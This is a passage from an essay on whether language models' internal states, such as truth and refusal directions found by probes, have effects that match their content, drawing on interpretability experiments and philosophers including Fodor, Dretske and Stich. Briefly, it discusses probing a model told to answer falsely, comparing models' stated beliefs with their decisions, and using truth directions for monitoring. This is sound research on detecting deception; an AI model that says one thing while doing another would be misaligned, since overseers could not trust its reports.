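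Even the success with OLMo is not evidence of a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because Jung and colleagues added the direction at every step of the story. Each event could have changed because of the direction added while the model was writing it. To test for a plan, they would have to change the state once, before an event, and check whether the model then wrote both the new event and the developments leading to it.

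## Truth and answer directions: reading a state and changing behaviour

A language model that reads "The city of Chicago is in Canada" must represent what the sentence says, but need not take it to be true. To have something like a belief, the model would also need a state that marks the sentence as true or false. Such a state should affect what the model says about Chicago in many contexts. Researchers have looked for one by training probes to separate true statements from false ones, then pushing activations along the directions the probes found. The direction that best separates the statements often works poorly for changing the model's behaviour.

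### A direction for truth

Early truth probes failed on simple negations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, report that one method's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had detected something that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not".

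A probe that appears to detect truth may instead detect how closely the words in a sentence are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, even in the false sentence "Paris is not in France". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to separate truth from such correlated features. They collected simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers, together with negations or opposites of many of them. For the language model LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of a statement about a city had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model gave to the text, but for negated statements the correlation was −0.63. A probe for likely text therefore could not serve as a probe for truth. In the two larger models they studied, however, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified translations of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, which shared vocabulary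 cannot explain.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes got almost every negated statement backwards, and the problem disappeared only in the middle layers.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether their directions affect what the model does. They gave it two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and a third one to label. At the end of a false third statement, they added a truth direction to the activations. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", they measured

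(D after the push − D before) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

A value of 0 means the push did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. For statements about Spanish words, the table compares directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, with the *mean difference*, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

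| Texts used to find the direction | 13B model, regression | 13B model, mean difference | 70B model, regression | 70B model, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Which number is larger | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Mean-difference and regression probes for truth classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model, pushing along the mean-difference direction changed the labels far more. The gap was much smaller in the 70B model, where regression sometimes did slightly better for pushes from true to false. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, repeated the experiment behind the strongest 13B result and obtained 0.88.

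The last row weakens the case that these directions represent truth. A direction for likely text moved the labels almost as much as the others, although likelihood is a bad guide to truth in general. For the Spanish statements, truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so we would expect the same effect whichever one the direction represents. Negated statements would distinguish the two. Adding a direction that means "these words go together" to a negated statement should favour "FALSE", whereas adding one that means "this statement is true" should favour "TRUE".

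### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state in a language model belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the state fits together across rephrasings and logical combinations, so that a model that marks a statement as true marks its negation as false.
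- *Uniformity*: the model marks truth in the same way whatever the subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, along with other information, in the way appropriate to a belief.

Researchers can check the first three by reading activations, but those checks can't distinguish truth from many other properties the state might represent. For example, "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners" coincide with "true" on nearly any list of uncontroversial facts.

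The use criterion comes closest to the tracking claim. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to advise someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should recommend the newspaper. This test is much harder than the labelling test in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, which a state that meant only "answer TRUE" could have passed. That reading is less likely because they found their directions in statements that stood alone, with no request for a label. However, they did not check whether the model drew further conclusions from the altered statement.

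Such checks are difficult because a belief's effects depend on what else the system is doing. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both benefit from true beliefs, but they would say different things. Researchers know which verb should follow a plural subject, but they rarely know a model's overall task in enough detail to predict the effect of changing a belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) studies the use of beliefs through behaviour, by comparing the beliefs that models report with the decisions they make.

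Recent evidence on the other standards is mixed. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities it measured for related statements rarely fit together exactly, but that modest adjustments generally made them fit. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reported that domain-specific truth directions steered a model much better than general ones. A general direction may therefore be good enough for monitoring a model even if the model mostly relies on narrower ones.

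### Why the best probe can be a poor push

Suppose that a content shifts a network's activations along a direction v. The activations also vary for other reasons, which are noise as far as the probe is concerned. Let S be the covariance matrix of this noise, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The linear probe that best separates the two cases points along

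w = S⁻¹v.

Marks and Tegmark prove that, given enough data, logistic regression finds this direction if the noise is normally distributed and the same in both cases.

In a network with two activations, let a true statement raise the first by 1 and leave the second alone, so that v = (1, 0). Other influences, such as the topic, give each activation a variance of 1 and usually move both together, with a correlation of 0.9. Then

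S⁻¹v = (1, −0.9) / 0.19,

and the probe points along (1, −0.9). The second activation contains no information about truth by itself, but it reveals how much of the first comes from the shared noise. Subtracting 0.9 times the second activation reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.19. With normally distributed noise, this raises the probe's accuracy from 69% to 87%. The cosine of the angle between the probe direction and v is 1/√1.81, or 0.74.

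Pushing along the probe direction lowers the second activation, which the content never does. The effect on later layers depends on how they combine the two activations. The table shows how much a push of length 1 changes the quantity those layers compute.

| Quantity computed by later layers | Push along v | Push along the probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | 1 | 0.74 |
| First + second | 1 | 0.07 |
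| First + 2 × second | 1 | −0.59 |
| First − 0.9 × second | 1 | 1.35 |

In the second row, the network uses the content, but pushing along an excellent probe's direction has almost no effect. In the third row, the push has the opposite of the intended effect. In the last row, later layers correct for the noise exactly as the probe does, so pushing along the probe direction works better than pushing along the mean difference. The algebra therefore explains how a direction that reads a state well can fail to change behaviour as intended, but it doesn't show that the mean difference will always steer better.

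Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the difference in three language models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They varied one number, λ, in

(S + λI)⁻¹v,

where I is the identity matrix and v is the mean difference. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a large one gives the mean difference. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction could win merely by doing more damage.

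For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering lay closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing did. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. This suggests that the later layers do not correct for noise as the probe does. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference. Directions between the two steered 27–56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

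### Readable from early in training

Xun followed the gap between reading and pushing through the training of six Pythia models, at eight stages from step 1,000 to step 143,000. At every size, logistic probes were nearly perfect from step 1,000. They scored at least 0.990, where guessing scores 0.5. Xun then added the probe's direction at one site in the model and measured how far the right answer's score moved relative to the best alternative. Random directions of the same length provided the comparison:

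z = (effect of probe direction − mean effect of random directions) / standard deviation of random effects.

Of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the 43 null results mentioned earlier are those with z between −2 and 2. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, the push made the right answer less likely, with z between −2.43 and −2.68. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

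Even if the probe directions were no better than random ones, about two of the 48 results would fall outside this range by chance, so the single success means little. The four early failures are harder to attribute to chance because they all have the same sign and occur close together. In these cases the probe direction may push the wrong way, as in the third row of the previous table.

Many of the null results are weak evidence about whether the models use the state, because the models had not yet learned the tasks, and a state can't drive an answer that the model has not learned to give. At first, the largest model's own answer scores distinguished right from wrong at 0.52, hardly better than guessing, and they passed 0.9 only at the end of training. The later stages of the model with 2.8 billion weights are more informative. Its answer scores eventually reached 0.97, yet pushing along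 the probe direction still had no detectable effect.

Xun defends testing a single direction at a single site because this is the most direct test of the assumption that a good direction for reading is also a good one for writing, and because using the same test everywhere makes the models comparable. Stronger pushes had no effect either. These are good reasons to accept that an accurate probe does not guarantee control. But Xun also suggests that later processing makes less and less use of what the probe reads, and the experiment can't establish that. A logistic probe's direction can fail to capture how later layers use the content, as in the second row of the previous table. Pushing along the mean difference would have helped to rule this out. The model may also hold the content in other places, which is why the first edits to Othello-GPT covered several layers.

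Steering at several layers has worked elsewhere. *Don't Ask* (2026) added probe directions at five neighbouring layers and had another model judge the resulting text. In 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept, adding the directions more strongly moved the text further in the intended direction. This doesn't contradict Xun's result, because the models and concepts were different and the researchers adjusted the strength for each combination, but it does show that probe directions can sometimes steer a model's output.

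The effect of an intervention can also depend on where in the model researchers make it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied two models with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Probes could read spatial information in the understanding pathway, but only removing a direction in the generation pathway selectively harmed spatial reasoning about text.

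Xun concludes that models become readable before they become steerable, but the probes were already nearly perfect at the first stage tested, so the experiment can't show what happened earlier. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, examined two Pythia models from the first training step. They measured how sensitive the models' prediction error was to small changes along the directions that probes use for properties such as part of speech. For 11 of 12 properties in one model and 9 of 12 in the other, this sensitivity first peaked before the probes improved fastest. Such sensitivity is weaker evidence that a model uses a direction than successful steering would be, but it suggests that a model can begin to depend on some directions before the property becomes easy to read.

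### Which features of a truth probe matter

Tiwari and colleagues started with a truth probe whose direction affects behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements were true or false. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18% of its answers.

They then divided the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them by how closely they line up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only two features were in the top 16 on both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 12% of answers, compared with 6% for the 16 that best matched the probe and 1% for random ones.

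The mismatch arises partly because the features were ranked by direction alone, and a feature can line up with the probe but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues also accounted for how active each feature was, they found 16 features whose removal changed about 18% of answers, as many as removing the whole direction did. This probe therefore reads something closer to what the model uses than the first ranking suggests.

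The direction of the changes casts doubt on whether these features represent truth. Among 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times. If the model was trying to answer incorrectly, a signal that a statement is true should have made it say "False", so removing that signal should have made "True" more likely. The result fits a signal to answer "True" better. However, the model followed the instruction poorly, since it had answered "True" to 89% of the statements before the removal. A model that reliably obeys instructions both to lie and to tell the truth would provide a cleaner test, because removing a truth signal should then have opposite effects under the two instructions.

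### The right answer inside, the wrong answer outside

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied cases where a probe finds the right answer but the model gives the wrong one. They asked language models about invented situations that contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, a probe recovered the right answer, meaning the one the stated evidence supports, at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35–53% of the time.

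To test whether the model used this information, Ding and Zhang removed the direction that best distinguished questions from their reversals, such as "Does A cause B?" and "Does B cause A?" In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The direction clearly affects the predictions, but it may encode more than the answer, because they built it from differences between paired questions, which also differ in wording. Erasing everything that a linear probe could use to read the answer reduced the difference by only 22%.

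Pushing the model's state along the direction hardly changed its yes-or-no answers. Replacing its whole state at layer 27 with the state from a matched question that agreed with common sense corrected 57% of its wrong answers. But Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so copying the entire state that late comes close to copying the answer, and the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

Changing the form of the question had a larger effect. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused the other, but 99% of the time when it had to choose between options A and B, each an arrow from one thing to the other. So the model had the information it needed to answer correctly. The state may keep its causal powers but fail to have its usual effect in the yes-or-no format, where common sense favours the opposite answer.

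That explanation requires the state found by the probe to cause the successful A/B answers. Removing the probe's direction while the model chooses between A and B would test this. There is some reason to doubt it. In one test on new kinds of question, the probe's accuracy fell to 8% while the model's own answers remained perfect, so the model must have used information that the probe did not read correctly.

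### What a belief should make a model do

If pushing on an internal state fails to change behaviour as expected, this counts against the tracking claim only if the state's content should have had that effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model made up an answer about 70% of the time, although a probe could perfectly distinguish invented from real entities from layer 5 onwards. They derived a refusal direction from the output weights for words such as "cannot". Its cosine was 0.12 with one direction that detects invented entities and −0.06 with the mean difference between invented and real entities.

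Galeone and colleagues present these nearly perpendicular directions as a gap between knowing and steering. But Fodor's account would lead us to expect separate states, because "there is no such place" is a belief and refusing to answer is an action. The belief should produce a refusal only when combined with something else, such as an aim not to make things up. A more serious problem is that adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often. If that direction represented "this entity does not exist", adding it should have made refusals more common or left them unchanged. The researchers think it captured differences in prompt structure instead.

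They found a much closer match for a state near the output. One direction could be used to tell whether the model was about to wrap its answer in code formatting marks, and adding that direction prevented this every time. However, the angle between independently constructed directions did not predict which behaviours they could steer.

Attempts to make models answer correctly have also failed. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing along a refusal direction worked, but pushing along a direction associated with correct answers had no comparable effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a correctness direction, and none consistently improved the answers in its small tests. Both results are compatible with the tracking claim, because becoming more confident that you know an answer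 does not give you the answer. A state with the content "I know this" should affect whether the model answers and how firmly.

Sadeghi and Becker measured such an effect by pushing the same three models towards a direction for "unknown" while the models answered factual questions. The share of wrong answers that turned into "I don't know" rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among answers the models had given inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points among those they had repeated consistently. Few wrong answers became right. These results are consistent with the direction meaning "I don't know this", which gives a reason to abstain and has less influence when the model strongly favours one answer. But most of the examples used to define "unknown" were questions the models had declined to answer, so the direction may just mean "decline to answer".

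## What the tests assume about content

Researchers who edited Othello-GPT took one of its states to mean "E2 is mine", and researchers who studied verbs in BERT took one of its states to mean "the subject is plural". Whether such experiments can count against the claim that causal powers track content depends on what gives a state its content.

If a state's content is whatever condition would make its effects appropriate, its causal powers track its content by definition. If its content is whatever it correlates with, its effects may not suit that content, or it may have no effects, so whether its causal powers track its content is an empirical question. If content depends on a system's history or surroundings, two networks with identical weights and activations could differ in content, and no intervention on either would reveal the difference. Philosophers have defended each of these views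 and mixtures of them.

### Content from effects

*Functional role semantics* holds that a state gets its content from how it interacts with other states. Geiger and colleagues assume that a network's inputs and outputs already have contents, and apply a version of this idea to the states in between. In the matching task, for example, the last two inputs might stand for two faces and the output for "yes" or "no". The variable B₂ then means that the two faces have the same expression, because of its role between inputs and output. The hidden units h₃ and h₄ inherit this content because they play the same role in the network. Geiger and colleagues leave open whether a state's role fully determines its content.

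On this view, the fit between the effects of h₃ and h₄ and their meaning is part of what gives them that meaning, so nobody could learn what they mean first and then discover the fit. Whether a network has a state with a given role is still an empirical question, because a role includes causes as well as effects. A state with the role of B₂ must respond to whether the second pair matches and influence the answer accordingly. A network can solve the task without any state that does both.

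The view becomes dangerous when researchers revise a state's content after a failed prediction, because if they could always do this, they would never find an exception to the tracking claim. Li, Tan and colleagues made such a revision when they decided that a state in GPT-2 small meant "R is true" and not "the whole statement is true". But their revision also implied that the model kept "P and Q" somewhere else, which could have been false, and a search found it there.

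A broad notion of causal role can let us assign a content to a network even when the state that most obviously carries it has no effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the matching task with two middle variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ computes the answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂, so changing D₁ alone has no effect on the output. But D₁ and D₂ together reveal whether the second pair matches, because the answer is "yes" exactly when both pairs show the same relation. If we redescribe the circuit in terms of D₁ and this derived value, it fits the simple model with B₁ and B₂. To set B₁, a researcher then has to override D₁ and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that uses only the second pair.

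Geiger and colleagues conclude that an operation on this circuit, not a set of its states, would carry the content "the first pair matches". The tracking claim should not be extended to such an operation, because the researcher who rewrites the rule for D₂ supplies the effects that the content is supposed to have.

### Information, use and error

Harding's three criteria draw on both correlation and effects. Geiger and colleagues apply them to B₂ in the simple model:

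- *Information*: when the model runs normally, B₂ correlates perfectly with whether the two faces have the same expression.
- *Use*: the model needs the right value of B₂ to give the right answer.
- *Misrepresentation*: if both faces are smiling and someone sets B₂ to 0, the model treats them as different and answers wrongly.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the use criterion to require that representations cause the model's behaviour. This makes part of Fodor's claim true by definition. For example, probes could read where phrases end from BERT's last layer, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance when the words were visible. Someone who accepts Harding's criteria will say that the state represented nothing in that task, so there was no content for its effects to match. Someone who equates representation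 with information, as is common in machine learning, will call it an exception to the tracking claim.

A state can meet the use criterion even if its causal powers don't fully parallel its content, because it can serve one task and have unsuitable effects in another. For example, a truth direction may affect which statements a model labels "TRUE" without affecting what the model infers from them. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general. Harding's criteria let us ask whether Othello-GPT represents the disc on E2 for the purpose of predicting legal moves, but not whether it represents the disc independently of any task.

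The same work also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, which requires that a representational state be capable of error, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. But without this requirement, it is hard to rule out contents so loose that the state is always right.

### Dogs, and foxes at dusk

Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and occasionally when they see a fox at dusk. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the person mistakes the fox for a dog. But if a state means whatever causes it, "dog or fox at dusk" fits better, and the person was not mistaken. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

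The same problem arises with the more complicated model of the matching network, in which B₂ means "the second pair matches, or consists of these two particular objects", and with the direction for truth in language models. A state that occurs with both true statements and plausible falsehoods might mean either "true" or "true or plausible". Probing cannot show which, because the researcher chose the labels the probe was trained on. The problem is worse in larger models, because the number of accidental correlations between activations and properties grows with model size, according to a proof reported in *The Concept of Representation in ML*.

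An invented unit shows the difficulty. Its input s is 1 for anything shaped like a dog or fox, its input r is 1 if the coat looks red, and its activation is max(0, s − r).

| In front of the camera | s | r | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fox in daylight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fox at dusk | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog dyed red | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews several ways to exclude the fox and reports that none is generally accepted. One is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light. Fodor asked why the state would then mean "dog" and not "dog in good light", and why it should keep the same meaning in poor light.

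The philosopher Fred Dretske developed another answer, that the state acquired the function of indicating dogs while the person was learning. Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning ends, but this has little force against a network whose weights stop changing at a known step. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a fox at dusk would have triggered the state during learning too, so the learner may just as well have learned "dog or fox at dusk". A trainer who labelled the fox "not a dog" could not have corrected the unit in the table by adjusting its weights, because the dog and the fox at dusk give it the same inputs. We could still call its response to the fox an error because the trainer wanted a dog detector. But that would explain the unit's content by the content of the trainer's intentions, and the theory was supposed to explain content without presupposing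 it.

Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Foxes cause the state only because dogs do, so breaking the link from dogs would also break the link from foxes, but not the other way round. The unit in the table fails this condition because dyeing every dog red would break the link from dogs but leave the link from foxes at dusk intact. Both links depend on the input (1, 0), so Fodor's theory suggests that the unit means "looks like a dog". Fodor knew that the steps between an object and the mind's response to it cause this kind of problem.

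The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised an objection that applies to every network experiment. Microelectrodes could presumably produce almost any brain state, including one that means "dog". They could do so even if dogs could not, so this cause does not depend on dogs. Patching activations does the same in a network. If a state lost its content whenever something could produce it artificially, no state that researchers can edit would mean anything. A workable theory therefore has to exclude such causes, and Fodor's conditions do not obviously do so.

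### Identical networks, different contents

In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain XYZ, a compound that looks and behaves like water but isn't H₂O. A person on Earth and their exact duplicate on Twin Earth both say "Water is wet". Many philosophers judge that the person on Earth is thinking about H₂O and the duplicate about XYZ, although their brains are in the same state.

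Othello-GPT could have a twin too, because it received each move only as an arbitrary code. A second network could learn from lists of moves in a game with seeds and pits whose rules match Othello's exactly. If the moves were written in the same codes, the network could end up with the same weights. If content depends on surroundings, a state that is about a disc in the first network is about a seed in the second, yet every edit would have the same effect in both. The editing experiments therefore support the content "E2 is mine" only on the assumption that the codes refer to Othello. This assumption is harmless in practice because the researchers know where the training data came from, but they did not learn that from an intervention.

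A theory that ties content to history has a similar consequence. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a person, the *Swampman*. On theories that derive content from evolution or learning, Swampman's thoughts would have no content at first. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains that Nicholas Shea accepts this result but holds that Swampman's states would gain content as he learned from feedback. Suppose somebody set a network's weights at random and happened to reproduce Othello-GPT. Edits to its board state would still produce the right legal moves, even though its states would have no content on a strictly historical theory.

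Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models have the causal history that content requires, despite learning only from text. They think this is especially true of models trained further on people's judgements of their answers. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the models in the main fact-editing experiments, had no such training. If content required it, the edits that made these models place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would have done so without changing any state that was about the tower.

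Fodor responded to Twin Earth by introducing *narrow content*, which exact duplicates share. It is a rule that assigns an ordinary content to each context. A "water" thought is about H₂O in a context like Earth's and about XYZ in one like Twin Earth's. Narrow content suits network experiments because copies of a network always have the same narrow contents and the same causal powers.

Stich, in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (reprinted in 2011), argued that narrow content is too coarse for psychology. If a trusted friend had told Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a fat cat in the room, she would have formed the same belief as a sighted and hearing person. But many sights and sounds that would give other people this belief could not have given it to her. A theory that classifies states by narrow content therefore groups together states with quite different causal roles.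 This limits the parallel but does not refute it, because most of the differences in Stich's example concern what causes the belief, whereas Fodor's generalisations about belief and desire mainly concern what the belief causes.

### Whether content itself is a cause

Everything so far concerns whether a state's effects fit its content. The semantic causation reading of Fodor's claim adds that the content helps to produce the effects. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich (1978) argued that much ordinary content cannot do so. Suppose someone makes an exact replica of Stich and asks both men whether they have ever tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. Both say yes. Stich's belief is true, but the replica's is false, because he has only just come into existence and has never tasted any wine. The two beliefs must therefore be different, yet they produce the same answer. Stich's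 premise was that psychology should explain behaviour only by properties that a person shares with every exact replica. He concluded that many beliefs, as people ordinarily identify them, cannot play a part in such explanations.

He proposed to use syntax instead. A state's syntax, in his sense, is its pattern of causal connections with other states, stimuli and behaviour, described as if the states were sentences with a grammatical form. On this theory, explanations need only syntax. Once we know what produces BERT's plural state and how later layers respond to it, saying that it means "plural" does not add another cause.

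Fodor replied that Stich had confused a law with the mechanism behind it. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, recounts Fodor's analogy. Tall parents tend to have tall children, but the mechanism involves genes, not height. Similarly, the laws of psychology could mention content even if the mechanisms respond only to syntax. Devitt objected that the laws of the mind simply are the laws of mental processes. He also complained that the debate conflates a symbol's physical form with its syntax, which is its role among other symbols. In a network, the activations are the form, and their role depends on the weights that act on them.

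Bogdan doubted that content determines effects even within one mind. A remark may prompt someone to act because it is new to them or bears on their plans. If they had already known it, it would have meant the same but had no effect. Similarly, in Hao and Linzen's experiments on BERT, changing the subject's number alone had no effect on the main verb where another verb in the sentence already showed that number. Bogdan's objection is a good one against the idea that a state's content alone fixes what it will do. It is weaker against Fodor's generalisations, which always involve several states together, because whether a remark is news depends largely on the content of the hearer's other beliefs.

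### Surroundings, structure and training

In *Content and Context*, Lynne Rudder Baker (1994) tried to show that content can make a causal difference even between exact duplicates. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Baker imagined another community where the word covers only jadeite. Two duplicates, one in each community, appear on matching quiz shows, look at a piece of nephrite and answer "The stone is jade". The English speaker wins the grand prize and the other loses. Baker held that the difference in what they believe causally explains the different outcomes.

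But the rules of the quiz also differ between the communities, and they seem enough to explain who wins. The losing contestant would have won if she had said the same words in the other studio. This is why Fodor compared causal powers across contexts. Baker replied that if such a test excluded contents, it would also exclude properties that other sciences need, such as being a planet. She may be right that a property can explain things even if it depends on surroundings. But her example concerns what happens after the contestant answers, and most network experiments measure only the answer.

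Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, challenged the assumption that syntax is more able than content to affect processing. The usual argument is that only physical structure, or something that depends on it alone, can affect processing, and that content also depends on surroundings. Figdor answered that physical structure may itself depend on surroundings. Some chemists argue that molecules have their familiar structures only because they interact with their environment. Some mirror-image molecules also have the same parts and bonds but different effects. For example, one form of ketamine is an anaesthetic, and the other can cause psychic disorders.

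These examples do not help much with artificial networks. An activation of 0.6 is the same number wherever the network is, and the next layer does the same arithmetic with it. Figdor's other point, that two properties can both be internal without one fixing the other, applies better. An object's mass, for example, does not fix its colour. A state's syntactic role also depends on more than its activations, since the same numbers would have different effects if the later weights were different. If a syntactic role can matter causally despite this, then content cannot be ruled out as a cause just because it too depends on more than the activations.

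In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Dretske thought that facts about what a state represents could be structuring causes of behaviour, so content would play its causal role in the state's history.

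If the umbrella robot's owner locked the umbrella stand on Sundays and trained the robot further, training could give the idle Sunday unit's connection to the output a negative weight, because the unit carries information about Sundays. To test this explanation, a researcher would have to change the training rather than the activations. If a second robot trained with a stand that was locked on random days, the same weight should stay near zero. Most experiments on the tracking claim edit an already trained network, so they cannot test Dretske's view.

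*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a widespread complaint that Dretske's account explains why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how content matters on each occasion. When the robot leaves its umbrella behind one Sunday, the unit's activation and the weight are enough to cause this, regardless of how the weight came about.

### Content as a difference-maker

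*Interventionism* is the view that one factor causally explains another if changing the first would systematically change the second. In *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, Rescorla (2018) argues that psychology explains behaviour by describing how it would have differed if something had altered a person's psychological states. On this account, content need not exert a force of its own alongside the physical causes. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla also uses interventionism to defend the relevance of content inside computers, and rejects the common view that computation is purely formal manipulation of symbols.

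Network experiments bear on this view more directly than on any other. In the hand-built matching network, replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) in h₃ and h₄ changes both activations but not their content, and the answer stays the same. Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 0) changes only one activation, but the content changes from "differs" to "matches", and so does the answer. A change in content is therefore a better predictor of a change in the answer than the number of altered activations is.

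Stich could reply that (1, 0) and (0, 1) also have the same syntactic role, since later layers treat them alike. To separate content from role, a researcher would have to vary one and keep the other fixed. If content depends on surroundings, the states of Othello-GPT and its twin have different contents but the same roles, and the two models' outputs are identical. If content instead depends on what causes a state, changing only the weights that act on the state afterwards gives it a new role but leaves its content the same, and the output changes. Since the output follows the role in both comparisons, interventions can show that differences in content correspond to differences in effects, but they do not support the idea that content contributes something beyond the role.

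Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, accept for the sake of argument that computation is insensitive to content, but deny that this makes content causally irrelevant. They start from the fact that one physical state can realise several formal computations. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high means true, but "or" if low means true. The voltages are the same in either case, so an experiment on the circuit could not show which computation it performs without assuming what the voltages mean.

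Egan argues that the mathematical function a state computes is enough to explain a cognitive ability, and that describing the state's content only helps people connect the theory with what interests them. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) argues instead that content helps explain the phenomena studied in some parts of the field. Anyone with Othello-GPT's weights could in principle calculate every output without mentioning a board. The calculation would show which moves the model predicts after an edit, but not that those moves are legal, because legality depends on where the discs are. To explain why the model gets the moves right, we have to say which of its states stand for which discs.
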